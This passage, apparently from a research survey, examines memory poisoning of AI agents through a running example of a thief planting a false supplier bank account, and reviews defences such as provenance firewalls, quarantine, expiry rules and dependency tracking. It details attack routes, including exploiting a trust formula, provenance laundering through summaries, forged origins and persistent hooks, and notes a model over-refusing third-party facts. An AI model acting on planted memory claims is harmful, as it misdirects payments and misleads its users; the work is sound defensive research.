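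*Forget to Improve* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate system that did better on accuracy. It scores each memory by its expected usefulness minus its expected harm, divided by its size. The harm score partly reflects doubtful provenance. Attacks succeeded on 75 per cent of the attacker's chosen queries when provenance was left out of the score, and on none when it was included. Accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly changed (60.5 per cent with provenance, compared with 60.4 without).

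The provenance score depends on where an entry came from, how often it has reinforced itself across sessions, and how much it resembles an injected instruction. A useful entry from another agent can therefore pass despite its outside origin, which may explain why accuracy didn't suffer. A false statement that doesn't resemble an instruction might also pass. When attackers forged an entry's origin to make it look like the agent's own, up to 30 per cent of attacks succeeded.

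### When low trust turns a claim against itself

The perfect result in Singh's flood test owes something to an odd feature of his formula. If a report names one of n possible values, the formula gives that value a likelihood of r and divides the rest equally among the others. Compared with any single alternative, the reported value therefore has a likelihood ratio of

r(n − 1) / (1 − r)

With two possible values, this ratio is below 1 whenever r is below 0.5. At a limit of 0.2 it is 1/4, so each false report cut the odds of the false value to a quarter of what they were, and the flood of reports strengthened belief in the true value. This also explains why Singh found that the defence held at any volume up to a limit of 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. At 0.55, each report multiplies the odds of the false value by 1.22, and fifty reports multiply them by about 23,000.

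Singh meant a limit of 0.2 to express little trust, but with two possible values the formula treats the source as wrong four times out of five, which would suit a habitual liar. A thief can exploit this by sending true messages through the low-trust channel. Suppose the assistant is choosing between the supplier's real account and the thief's, and is 99 per cent sure of the real one. Each message giving the real account number divides the odds on that account by four, so after four messages the assistant's belief in it has fallen to 28 per cent. The assistant now considers the thief's account more likely, although none of the messages mentioned it. Singh did not test this attack, but it follows from the formula.

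An attacker can also exploit the number of candidate values. A limit of 0.2 gives a ratio of exactly 1 with five values and 2.25 with ten, and any ratio above 1 makes false reports count in the attacker's favour. Nous adds a new value whenever a report mentions one, so an attacker could name several invented accounts until there were enough values for his later messages to work.

The same feature also works against honest people. Hedged wording scored about 0.23, so a careful colleague who said she thought the old account was still correct would make the assistant less sure of it. This may partly explain why true corrections did so badly at a limit of 0.3, and why Nous was never right when the true claim was hedged.

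Bovens and Hartmann's randomiser suggests a repair. Let t be the probability that the source is reliable, and assume that an unreliable source picks one of the n values at random. The reported value then has a likelihood of t + (1 − t)/n, and each of the others has (1 − t)/n. The ratio of the first likelihood to the second can't fall below 1, so a report from an untrusted source may add no support to a claim, but it can no longer make a true claim less credible.

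However, the repair removes the accidental protection against floods. With two values and a t of only 0.1, the ratio is 1.22, and fifty false reports would again multiply the odds by about 23,000. The system has to prevent this by counting reports correctly. If it treats all fifty as one report, belief in a thief's account rises only from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Since one person can write from fifty addresses, the system would have to count all unverified senders as one source until something outside their messages showed that they were separate. Several honest strangers reporting the same change of bank would then carry no more weight than one.

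## When stored claims should expire

Even an account number that the finance department has confirmed can become wrong, because suppliers sometimes change banks. An assistant could allow for this by trusting each note less as it gets older. That helps with claims that have gone out of date, but not with claims that were already false when the assistant saved them.

### Out of date or false from the start

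A claim is stale if it was true when the agent saved it but a change in the world has since made it false. The thief's account number isn't stale, because it was never the supplier's. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) drew a related distinction in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*. An update changes beliefs to match a world that has changed, for example after an employee gets a 5 per cent raise, while a revision takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same. They argued that the AGM postulates need drastic changes to describe updates.

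Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, trace the difference to how claims refer to time. "The block is on the table" can stop being true, but "At time 0 the block is on the table" can't. Similarly, a note that the supplier uses a certain account may become false, but a note that the supplier used it on 3 March will stay true if it was ever true.

The thief gains by presenting his claim as an update. If he wrote that the account on file had always been wrong, he would contradict the contract and a year of successful payments, whereas a recent change of bank is consistent with both. Friedman and Halpern show that the standard form of update attributes new observations to recent changes, so an assistant that followed it would readily accept his story.

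A simple formula separates the two risks:

P(true now) = (1 − f)(1 − h)^t

Here f is the probability that the claim was false when the agent saved it, h is the yearly probability that a true claim stops being true, and t is the claim's age in years. Suppose 2 per cent of suppliers change banks each year. If the finance department checked an account number three years ago and f is 0.001, the probability that the number is still correct is 0.94. The number in the unverified email had only a 0.65 probability of being correct on the day it arrived, but an assistant that trusted newer claims more would choose it.

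Waiting doesn't change f. A year of successful payments would be evidence that the number was right, but a year in which nobody uses the note provides none.

### How decay can help an attacker

Singh's memory system, Nous, includes a rule that lowers confidence over time:

p(t) = λ^t p(0) + (1 − λ^t)/n

p(0) is the probability of a value at its last update, t is the time since then, and n is the number of possible values. The retention factor λ, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of decay and can differ between kinds of fact. As t grows, every value approaches a probability of 1/n, so the agent ends up with no preference among them.

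Suppose λ is 0.9 a month and the store lists two accounts, the real one with a probability of 0.95 and the thief's with 0.05. After a year, λ^12 is about 0.28, and belief in the real account is

0.28 × 0.95 + 0.72 × 0.5 ≈ 0.63

The thief then sends a weak report with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of his account. The report would have lowered the fresh belief in the real account from 0.95 to about 0.90, but it lowers the decayed belief from 0.63 to 0.46, so the assistant now prefers the thief's account. Decay had already raised belief in his account from 0.05 to 0.37 without any new evidence.

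Part of the problem is the choice of λ. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, a study of human decisions, derived how a reasoner should discount old evidence when the world can change without warning. The right rate depends on how often the world changes. With two possible values, Singh's rule is equivalent to assuming that the true value switches with probability (1 − λ)/2 each period, so a λ of 0.9 a month implies a 5 per cent chance of a switch every month. That is far too high for a bank account. At 2 per cent a year, belief in the real account would fall only from 0.95 to 0.93, and the weak report would then lower it to 0.87.

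The rule also gives the lost probability to the rival values listed in the store. If the rule assigned it to "unknown" instead, the real account would remain 19 times as likely as the thief's before the weak report and 9.5 times as likely after it. The assistant would be unsure of both accounts and have a reason to ask somebody.

Nous also deletes facts that have become too uncertain, so decay could eventually remove the real account number and leave nothing in the store to contradict the thief's. Singh's tests on long conversations never triggered decay, and he notes that they provide no evidence for or against it.

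### A defence that lowers trust with age

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also used decay in the defence they built for a hospital-records agent. When the agent searches its memory, the system lowers each entry's original trust score according to its age and ignores entries that fall below a threshold. It then ranks the remaining entries by trust and similarity to the request. The researchers predicted that attacks would succeed less often over time as old poisoned entries lost trust.

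Their results don't test this prediction, because neither run compared the same store with and without decay. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected every entry, so there was nothing to decay. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the researchers simulated retrieval with a threshold of 0.5, and the filter removed none of the 82 stored entries because all still had a score of 1.0.

A longer test might not have helped. If trust fell by a tenth each month, a score of 1.0 would drop below 0.5 after seven months, and the 54 poisoned entries would disappear along with the 28 honest ones of the same age. Honest entries from before the attack would disappear first, although they can protect the agent. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, attacks on GPT-4o-mini made it use the wrong patient's data 62 per cent of the time when its memory started empty, but under 7 per cent of the time when the memory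 started with six honest records, two of them about the patient concerned.

Forgetting has worked better when systems use something other than age to decide what to forget. Wu and colleagues' system, which considers provenance, reduced the presence of poison already in the store to a fifth of its earlier level within three rounds, while keeping honest entries. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for memories that produce unusual activation patterns when slightly disturbed, then suppresses those and reinforces the others. The paper reports that this reduced the success of one class of memory attack by over 95 per cent.

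### How long poison keeps its influence

In the MemoryDojo tests, Yang and colleagues tracked a poisoned entry's influence over the sequences of mixed work. In A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora, the share of sessions that met the attacker's goal fell as more sessions passed after the attack. In Letta, it was still about 15 per cent after more than 30 sessions.

Most of the four systems retrieved the poisoned entries less often in later sessions, but a closely matching request could still bring one back.

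Older entries can also weaken a new attack. In sequences of sessions on one kind of work, agents using Letta met the attacker's goal in 46 per cent of later sessions when the refined hostile text arrived in the first session, and in 7 per cent when it arrived halfway through. Agents using Mem0 showed no such benefit, with 21 per cent for the early attack and 25 per cent for the later one.

A poisoned entry can outlast any time limit if the agent keeps writing new versions of it. Suppose the assistant pays the thief every month and saves a note each time. If each note restores belief in his account to 0.95, a decay rate of 0.9 a month will never take it below about 0.90. A memory system can also rewrite an older, harmless entry to include the poison, and the entry may keep its original date. A claim's age should therefore start from the date of the evidence behind it, in this case the thief's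 email, and only new evidence from outside the store should reset it.

### Four expiry rules

The table applies four rules to two entries in the assistant's store. Each entry's age starts from the day the assistant saved it, and the assistant has not used either entry since then.

| Rule | Real account, saved a year ago | Thief's account, saved three weeks ago |
|---|---|---|
| Delete after 28 days without use | Deleted | Kept |
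| Review after six months | Due for a check | Not yet due |
| Permission to pay lapses after six months | Kept, but no payments until a check | Payments allowed |
| Newer claim supersedes older one | Kept as a former account | Treated as current |

If expiry rules count from the date a claim was stored, they favour a thief who plants a false number in an agent's memory, because his entry is newer than the real one. Review dates and permissions to use a claim should instead run from its last independent check. They then stop favouring the thief, because nobody has ever checked his number.

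GitHub (2026) introduced a 28-day lifetime for the memories of Copilot, its programming assistant, to prevent stale information. According to GitHub's documentation, the timer may restart when Copilot validates and uses a memory. The same lifetime would work badly for an office assistant that makes monthly payments, because in most months a stored account number would expire just before the next payment. The assistant would then have to find the number again, perhaps by searching an inbox that contained the thief's email.

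Besides using the timer, Copilot stores each fact about a software project with a citation to the code that supports it, and checks that code before using the fact. GitHub (2026) reports that its engineers tested this design by planting facts that contradicted the code, with citations to irrelevant or nonexistent lines. Agents consistently found and corrected them, although GitHub gives no figures. An attacker could make a false claim harder to catch by citing something that supports it. If the office assistant's note cited the thief's email, rereading the email would confirm the number every time. The assistant has to check the number against a source the thief can't write to, such as the finance department's records.

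Deleting old entries can also remove useful knowledge. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) tested memory systems on the invented histories of six users. One system kept a summary of limited size and dropped older material to make room. Its accuracy on questions about the earliest events fell from 96 per cent after three weeks to 72 per cent after nine. A system that stored linked facts without a size limit improved from 94 to 100 per cent.

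A review date avoids this loss by prompting a check without deleting anything, and it can depend on how quickly a kind of fact changes. *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating* gives a formula for two possible values that implies a limit on confidence. If the true value switches with probability H during some period, the odds on the old value at the end can't exceed

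(1 − H)/H

however strong the original evidence was. With an H of 0.01, the limit is 99 to 1, or a probability of 0.99, which is what the assistant needed before making a payment of 50,000. If 2 per cent of suppliers change banks each year, even a perfectly verified account number reaches this limit after about six months. For a payment of 5,000, with the same cost of delay, the assistant needs a probability of only 0.9, and the number would last about five years. These intervals are cautious, since a payment to a supplier's closed account will often come back, while a payment to a thief usually won't.

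Setting review dates by type of claim requires the system to classify claims correctly. Spencer sorted facts into five classes, from permanent to ephemeral, and found that 75 per cent of 161 test facts ended up in the expected class. In one error, a system filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, and an entry about a passing cold then replaced it.

If only the permission to act expires, the assistant can still report the old account number and compare it with a new one, but it can't make a payment until somebody checks. Unlike decay, this doesn't make the thief's number easier to believe, because the old record still counts fully against it. The drawback is the extra work, since a company with 1,000 suppliers and six-month permissions would need about 2,000 checks a year.

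### Replacing a claim without deleting it

Supersession marks an old claim as replaced but keeps the record. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes how an ordinary search returns the old and current values together without showing which is current. A fixed rule that removed replaced values from the search reduced errors from stale facts to about zero. *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026) confirmed the result using real bug fixes from GitHub.

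The system records both when a fact was true (its valid time) and when the store received it (its transaction time). The thief could put any date on the supposed change of bank, but he couldn't choose the transaction time. An investigator could use the transaction times to work out what the assistant had on record on the day of each payment.

Supersession does nothing against poisoning if any newer claim can replace an older one. In Singh's simulation, a single false report always corrupted a memory that kept the newest value. The system also needs a rule about who may replace a claim, such as allowing only the finance department to replace an account number. If a false claim still gets through, the retained record makes the real number easy to restore.

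The old value can cause errors, depending on how it appears in the model's context. Spencer found that systems answered 79 of 81 questions about past values correctly when the new record mentioned the old value in a sentence, compared with 72 of 81 when they stored separate dated versions. He attributes the difference to outdated values reappearing in the model's context. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 conflicts between old and new information, found that models could recognise a memory as outdated and still fail to apply the new one. Questions that assumed the old information was true often misled them. An agent asked to "pay the usual account" might therefore use an account number that has since been replaced.

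None of these rules can distinguish a real change from a false one by date alone. *CAPTURE* (2026) studied this problem for users' preferences, which also undergo genuine changes, and concluded that no fixed rule based on recency or provenance solves it. Its system estimates whether each change is authentic, which improved its resistance to poisoning and its ability to learn. But against attackers who adapted to the defence, it had no clear advantage over a provenance filter.

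### Why a claim in the weights has no expiry date

A claim in a model's weights has no separate record that could carry a date, so nothing shows when the model learned a particular account number. The training cut-off is a single date that covers everything the model learned.

The weights also stay the same while the company uses the model, so a false account number has as much influence after a year as on the first day. Further training can weaken it, as clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but that depends on what the new training data contains. Replacing the model is a crude form of expiry because it removes everything in the old weights at once, and the new model can learn the same false number if its developer reuses the poisoned documents. The company can still limit how the assistant uses what it learned in training by requiring a recently verified record for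 every payment, whatever number the model produces.

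## Quarantining unverified claims and withdrawing what depends on them

When the thief's email arrives, the assistant can quarantine its claim. It records the account number and the sender, but doesn't present the number as correct or use it for payments until somebody has checked it. If the assistant rejected the claim outright, it would lose the number, which the company will want if the supplier really has changed banks. Quarantine works only if the restriction stays with the claim while the agent summarises it, retrieves it and builds on it. If a false claim gets through, the agent has to withdraw both the claim and whatever it concluded from it.

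### Three points at which to hold a claim back

An agent can apply quarantine when it saves a claim, when it retrieves the claim, or when an action would rest on it.

The best time to record a claim's source is when the agent saves it, because the email is still in the agent's context. The memory system can store "an unknown sender gives this account number" separately from the company's confirmed records. But nobody knows yet what the claim will be used for, so a strict rule at this stage holds back harmless claims along with dangerous ones.

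The system can decide what to retrieve based on the request. For example, it should show the email to an accountant who asks whether the supplier has written about its bank, but not to a routine that fills in payments.

A check made just before the assistant acts compares the details of a proposed payment with the claims that support them. It can stop the payment even if the earlier checks failed, and it leaves those claims available for harmless uses. It covers only actions that pass through it, so it won't run if the assistant tells a colleague the thief's number and she makes the payment herself.

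### How summaries launder a claim

All of these checks depend on knowing where the claim came from, and summarising often removes that information. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. In their tests, an agent read hostile outside material, a language model condensed it into a memory, and the agent used the memory in a later task. In the supplier story, an email from an unknown sender might become a note that the user pays this supplier at the new account. The note keeps the account number but omits the sender, so it looks like a record of the user's own practice.

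Some of the tests used tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark covering banking, travel, Slack and office work. Across six models, 96 to 100 per cent of the summaries presented the outside material as user history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out a high-risk action nobody had authorised, which happened in only 5 to 49 per cent of cases. A memory can therefore lose its source without causing immediate harm, but the harm may come later, with a different request.

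Filters for hostile wording do badly after summarization, because the summary has usually removed that wording. A filter for typical prompt-injection phrases stopped none of the attacks in several of the tests.

### A firewall between memory and action

Xu and colleagues' remedy, published in July 2026, is the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall. It works in three steps.

When the agent saves a memory, a language model writes the text, but the surrounding software records the source and a trust level. From lowest to highest, the levels are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The model can't change the assigned level, so a claim in an email that the user has already confirmed the new account doesn't raise it.

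When the agent proposes an action, the firewall looks for the memories that support its specific details, such as the account number. If the agent cites a memory, the firewall uses that one. Otherwise, it searches the stored records for the number and keeps every match. A confirmed memory about a different account therefore can't support an action involving a thief's account.

The firewall then applies a limit to each claim:

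authority(q) ≤ the lowest authority(o) among the sources o that support q

Here q is a single claim within a memory. If one note combines the payment date from a contract with the account number from an email, the date keeps the contract's authority and the number gets only the email's. The rule resembles Singh's cap on trust, but it governs what the agent may do, not how strongly the agent should believe the claim. Searching and reading need only external authority, and opening a saved workflow needs user history. Payments, outgoing emails, deletions and password changes need a recorded confirmation from the user.

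When a trusted tool reads outside material, its output has the same low authority as that material. This rule addresses the relay attack that defeated Singh's cap.

The table compares the firewall with a filter that blocks memories containing suspicious content, such as payment terms or web addresses.

| Test | No defence: attacks that succeeded (%) | Content filter: attacks that succeeded (%) | Content filter: legitimate actions blocked (%) | Firewall: attacks that succeeded (%) | Firewall: legitimate actions blocked (%) |
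|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | 93 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented cases with indirect wording | 93 | 93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Records of real AgentDojo runs | 100 | 52 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Working web server | 100 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The firewall's perfect scores are largely due to how the tests were designed. Every legitimate high-risk action came with a recorded confirmation and no attack did, so a program that read the records correctly was almost certain to tell the two apart. The results with damaged records are more informative. When the researchers forged 10 per cent of the confirmations, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded, and when they mislabelled 10 per cent of the risky actions as harmless, 11.2 per cent did. Deleting 20 per cent of the source records let no attacks through, but the firewall blocked 18.6 per cent of legitimate actions.

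The check at the point of action was essential. When the summaries named their sources in the text but no program enforced the limits, attacks on the invented cases succeeded 97 per cent of the time with one model and every time with another.

### Reporting a claim without asserting it

An assistant that never pays the thief can still mislead people by stating his account number as fact. Veracium, a memory library that Spencer released in July 2026, addresses this by storing what a third party says as a claim made by that party. It stores the supplier email as "this sender claims that the account is X", which is true even though the account number is false.

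If a record combines information from several sources, Veracium gives it the trust level of the least trusted one. When the agent answers a question, a further check prevents it from asserting anything that only third parties support. Such a claim can appear only in a separate part of the answer marked as unverified. If asked for the supplier's account, the assistant would give the one on file and could add that an unconfirmed email mentions another.

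Spencer tested the underlying storage methods before building the library. He planted one false claim for each of 14 invented users and asked about each claim three times. A store that kept third-party statements as claims led to no false assertions. Two stores that rewrote everything as plain statements each failed on 2 of the 14 claims. One of these two was the layered design that Veracium is based on, which adds a written summary on top of the store of claims. With only 14 claims, zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 19 per cent.

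In a separate test with six fraudulent emails of increasing plausibility, the store of claims again led to no false assertions, while a store of plain statements led to three. Marking a claim "unconfirmed" in the text didn't stop the assistant from asserting it. But the full transcript of the emails and chats did as well as the store of claims on the 14 planted claims, because it still showed who had written what. The false assertions seem to come from rewriting a statement without saying who made it.

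One unverified claim escaped quarantine through the agent's record of events. The agent had noted that it received a renewal notice for $890, and because of that note, the price appeared in a later answer. Similarly, a log entry saying that an email about account X had arrived would put X back into the assistant's context.

These results don't cover the finished library, which Spencer tested only with an internal check. The check used 200 conversations from a public collection, with invented attacks inserted into 15 per cent of the turns. It found no leaks, but he calls it a smoke test, not evidence that the library is ready for production.

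### What should release a claim

There must be a way to release a claim from quarantine, or the company will never learn of a real change of bank. The strongest basis for release is confirmation through a channel the sender doesn't control, such as a call to the phone number already on file.

Agreement between independent sources can also justify release if the system traces each report to its origin. Spencer cites work by Louck that lists manufactured corroboration among the ways to launder a claim, along with the agent's own summaries and trusted tools that repeat what they have read. The firewall avoids this problem by giving no credit for agreement, so the claim stays at external authority until somebody confirms it, however many letters support the new account.

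An authorised person can also release a claim, but the approval should be narrow. In Xu and colleagues' design, a confirmation applies to one user, one target and one class of action, and it can include an expiry date or a limit on the amount. Approving a payment of 500 to the new account would then not permit a later payment of 50,000. The researchers tested only a plain yes or no, so they don't know how well the finer limits work. They also exclude attacks that trick the user into giving a real confirmation. An accountant who sees only "Approve payment to supplier?" may well click yes, so the request should show the old account number, the new one and the email that supplied the new one.

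### Recording the reasons for a belief

Suppose nobody caught the email. The assistant saved the thief's account number, used it to set up a monthly payment schedule, and then saved a procedure for paying this supplier's invoices from the schedule without asking. When the company discovers the fraud and deletes the account number, the schedule and the procedure are still in place.

Truth maintenance systems address this problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, trace their system for agent memory back to two earlier designs. Doyle's, from 1979, reconsiders a belief when its recorded justification fails, and de Kleer's, from 1986, labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. The table shows both designs applied to the supplier case, with the added detail that a manager had separately told the assistant to pay this supplier's invoices without asking.

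| Belief | Justification (Doyle) | Sets of assumptions (de Kleer) |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier uses the thief's account | The email | {email genuine} |
| Pay that account on the first of each month | The account claim together with the contract | {email genuine, contract current} |
| Pay this supplier's invoices without asking | The payment schedule, or the manager's instruction | {email genuine, contract current} or {instruction genuine} |

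When the company withdraws the email as a reason in Doyle's system, the account claim loses its only justification, so the system withdraws it. The system also withdraws the schedule, which needs both the account claim and the contract, although the contract remains valid. The procedure loses the schedule as a reason but stays because the manager's instruction still supports it. Without that instruction, the procedure would be withdrawn as well. Even with the procedure in place, the assistant still needs a verified account number before it can pay anyone.

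De Kleer's system removes every set that contains "email genuine". The first two beliefs then have no sets left, and the procedure still has one. The labels could also be used for quarantine, by allowing a payment only if at least one set contains nothing unverified. The assistant could then prepare a payment on the assumption that the email is genuine, but could not send the payment. However, the number of sets can grow exponentially as beliefs combine.

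Both methods need protection against circular reasons. If the assistant treats its record of paying the thief as a reason to believe the account number, the number and the record support each other, and both can survive the withdrawal of the email. Falkenhainer (2013), in *Towards a General-Purpose Belief Maintenance System*, a paper from the 1980s that extends Doyle's design to degrees of belief, shows why such loops matter even before anyone withdraws anything. When nothing counts against a claim, his system combines two supports a and c into

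1 − (1 − a)(1 − c)

If the email supports the account number to degree 0.65 and the payment record adds the same 0.65 back as support for the number, belief in the number rises to about 0.88, although all the evidence comes from one email. Falkenhainer's program reports an error when it finds a loop like this. An agent's memory would contain many such loops, because the agent constantly records actions it based on its own earlier notes.

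### Finding dependencies in conversations

In the classical systems, the program that draws a conclusion also supplies the reasons for it. An agent's memory usually contains only sentences, so the dependencies between them have to be inferred.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called Tether, which asks the model to record, as it works, what each memory depends on. In the test, an agent decides whether to publish items such as software libraries. A library passes verification only if everything it relies on also passes, so revoking one signing key can make many libraries fail. The revocation notice names only the key, not the libraries affected.

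In Tether, when the model saves the result of a check, it also lists the exact items the result rests on. Before the agent reads its memory, a program follows these links through the whole store. If any supporting item has failed or has a newer version, the program presents the old result as unsettled rather than false, because losing a reason for a claim is not evidence against it. The agent can then check again. Unlike Doyle's system, Tether doesn't look for another justification that might still support the old result.

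The agent received 1,364 requests to publish items that had become unsafe because of a failure elsewhere. With an ordinary memory of facts, it published 844 of them (62 per cent). With Tether, it published 4 (0.3 per cent). Over all requests, the agent with Tether made 37 per cent fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Suspending every stored result after any failure was as safe as Tether but took 32 per cent more checks.

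These figures come from conversations in which each dependency was stated in the same session as the result it supported, and Tether recorded 99.8 per cent of the links. When the dependencies were stated in an earlier session, Tether recorded 84 per cent of the links and the agent published 9.4 per cent of the unsafe items. When they were stated in a later session, Tether recorded 66 per cent and the agent published 22.1 per cent. Missing links explain nearly all of the unsafe items published. In these tests, the agent published 40 of the 81 unsafe items whose chain of links had a gap, but only 1 of the 370 whose chain was complete. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the agent published 30 per cent of the unsafe items even when the dependencies were stated in the same session as the results.

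The supplier case resembles the harder tests because the email, the schedule and the procedure could easily come from three different sessions. None of these experiments involved an attacker, and a thief might word a claim so that the model linked it to the wrong source.

PACMI does more than Tether after it finds a dependent memory. It gives each memory one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. When new evidence replaces a memory, PACMI marks that memory as superseded, a claim it supported as needing verification, and a decision that used the claim as historical only. It keeps the text of all three in the store.

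On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29. PACMI made 11 errors without tracing dependencies, so that step contributed less than the overall gap suggests, and the difference it made fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Each test had only six stored memories, and the model usually had the new evidence alongside the old, so it could often work out the consequences without tracing. The researchers also supplied all the links between memories, which was the difficult part for Tether.

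PACMI's states suit claims that were once true. If the system marked the thief's account number as superseded, the assistant might later report that the supplier used that account in March. A poisoned claim needs a state that means "never valid". PACMI's software includes a state that removes a memory from retrieval, but the researchers didn't test it.

### Repairing what a withdrawal leaves behind

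Withdrawing a claim can leave the agent without an answer it needs. After the fraud, for example, the assistant's list of suppliers with no overdue invoices is wrong, because the assistant counted the payment to the thief as a payment to the supplier. It has to notice the error and work out a new list.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, measured these abilities separately, using memories that a model had derived from a person's records, such as a list of important contacts. The share of changed memories that the agent gets right afterwards is

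(1 − m)r + ma

where m is the share of changes it misses, r is how often its repairs are correct, and a is how often its answers are correct anyway when it has missed a change. After one kind of change, a memory that noticed nothing answered 7.5 per cent of the affected questions correctly. A memory that noticed nearly every change and asked the model for a new value got 6.7 per cent right, because the model's repairs were so poor.

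A system can notice changes by having the model cite the records behind each memory, then watching those records. This method missed 16.9 per cent of changed memories after someone revised the records, and 32.4 per cent after the person changed a definition, such as what counts as an important contact. Most misses involved records that became relevant only after the model had written its citations. The method worked much better when someone deleted a cited record, which is the closest case to withdrawing a poisoned email. In that case, it raised the share of correct answers by 42.5 percentage points, averaged over two repair methods.

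Repair was harder. When the correct value depended on applying a definition to many records, four open-weight models got at most 25 per cent of the changed values right, while a program that applied the definition exactly got at least 91 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 92 per cent when it could read every relevant record, but it used up to 44,000 tokens for one value. For the list of overdue invoices, a short program that reads the payment records would use less compute and be more reliable.

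An agent that has been away faces the same problem all at once. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that decides which memories an agent may act on when it rejoins a team. The system compares what the agent knew when it left with what changed during its absence. It then checks whether the agent has permission to use each memory, and whether that memory is still current, applies to the task and has a recorded source. The source check establishes where a statement came from, not whether it is true, so the thief's email would pass it.

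In tests based on conflicts between agents, TRACE kept 93 to 98 per cent of the valid information and rejected 98 to 99 per cent of the invalid information. Starting again with an empty memory rejected all the invalid information, but all the valid information too. TRACE did less well when a change affected a memory without mentioning it, as when a new destination makes an old train booking useless. In these cases it rejected 88 per cent of the outdated information with Gemini 3 Flash, but only about half with the Qwen and DeepSeek models. The thief's schedule and procedure would be such cases, since a notice about a forged email mentions neither.

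### What the defences cost

Nearly everything an agent reads is harmless, so most of a defence's drawbacks appear when nobody is attacking. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, September 2026) tested four simple defences on ordinary conversations in three runs, each with 750 turns and 255 questions.

| Defence | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Extra tokens (%) | What it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
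| Filter for known attack phrases | +0.7 | 0 | Nothing |
| Source check when saving | +0.8 | 0 | Nothing |
| Model inspects each turn before saving | +4.7 | 1.5 | 0.4% of turns |
| Model inspects each retrieved memory | +0.6 | 3.0 | 2.2% of memories |
| All four | +4.7 | 4.5 | 0.4% of turns and 1.3% of memories |

Bhowmik found no detectable loss of accuracy, although he could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. He doesn't count the gains of 4.7 points as a benefit, because blocking one turn changes which memories the system extracts afterwards, which can shift the scores by several points. An earlier version of the study reported that inspecting retrieved memories lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but about two thirds of that drop came from running the defence on a different model from the baseline.

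Accuracy scores don't reflect all the damage done by the inspection at retrieval, which withheld at least one memory from 14.9 per cent of the questions. In a sample of 50 memories that it dropped, the content justified dropping only 2, and 26 were relevant to the question. The inspecting model saw a short extract without the question or the original conversation, so it had little basis for its decisions. This is a reason to decide a claim's status when the agent saves it and have later checks use the recorded status.

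The study provides little evidence of how much quarantine by source would disrupt legitimate work. Its conversations carried no information about where each turn came from, so the source check treated everything as the user's own words and had nothing to block. In a company's inbox, which is full of outside material, a source check would act constantly. Xu and colleagues found one such disruption with their firewall. When they added 20 irrelevant memories to each case and let the system retrieve ten, it blocked 21 per cent of legitimate actions because it hadn't retrieved the user's confirmation. Retrieving 20 reduced this to 1 per cent.

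Dependency tracking adds overhead. Tether needed far fewer checks than an agent that verified everything, but more than twice as many as an agent that trusted its memory. TRACE used about 2.3 times as many tokens as simpler methods in the tests with unstated changes.

The more serious objection to quarantine is that much of what people need to know comes from third parties. When Spencer gave a model all the documents behind 220 test questions, it failed to answer 5 of the questions. He traces these failures to the model's refusal to state facts supported only by someone else's email, such as one from a relative. The same caution protects against false claims, so a system can look safe partly because it rejects true ones too. Singh's cap on trust similarly blocked many honest corrections.

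Quarantining claims by subject reduces this loss. In one of Spencer's tests, a rule quarantined all payment demands, regardless of sender. It stopped a request for a bank transfer from someone posing as a known contact but let through a relative's message about a change of venue. He gives no failure rates for the rule, but checking changes to bank details by phone looks manageable. If a company has 1,000 suppliers and 2 per cent of them change banks each year, it would make about 20 calls a year for genuine changes, plus one for each false claim.

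## What each kind of poisoning means for relying on an agent

The company that paid the thief has to decide whether it can keep using the office assistant, as do the accountant who gives the assistant work and the payments agent that uses its information. Their decisions depend on how far the poison has spread and what evidence could show that it is gone.

### How far the damage extends

A poisoned memory affects anyone who relies on an agent that reads the store containing it. Another company's assistant can run on the same model without reading that store. Bhardwaj warns that when a cloud service holds many customers' memories, entries from one compromised agent could affect other customers, so his own system keeps the store on the user's machine.

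Developers sometimes share data between sessions by accident. In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, Velida describes a health-data assistant he built for himself. It cached tool results by the date they covered but not by session, so one session could receive another's result. That matters little with one user, but it would be a serious fault in an assistant used by a whole company.

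Poison can also spread beyond the memory files. OWASP describes MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code. After a user copied a software project and approved installing the packages it needed, hostile content reached both the agent's memory and its global hooks, which are scripts that can affect every interaction. The hostile content then influenced other projects and survived restarts. Anthropic stopped loading user memories into the system prompt, which closed that route. Deleting only the memory files from an infected machine would have left the hooks in place.

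Poison in the weights is present in every copy of the model. If it entered during pretraining, models that other companies have fine-tuned from the original may have it too. In the supplier story, it entered during the company's own fine-tuning, so only the company's version has it. Even poison that is in many copies may harm few people, because a backdoor that responds to one company's invoice code may never activate anywhere else.

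The two cases call for different first steps:

| Who | If the memory is poisoned | If the weights are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| User | Check recent work that may have used the store, and start new work without it | Check recent work of every kind, since clearing the memory won't help |
| Operator (the company running the agent) | Disconnect the store, keep a copy as evidence and warn everyone who shares it | Stop the agent from acting without approval, change the model and warn whoever supplied it |
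| Another agent | Suspend claims that came from the store and check them at their source | Suspend the agent's unsupported claims, and don't count agreement from other copies of its model |

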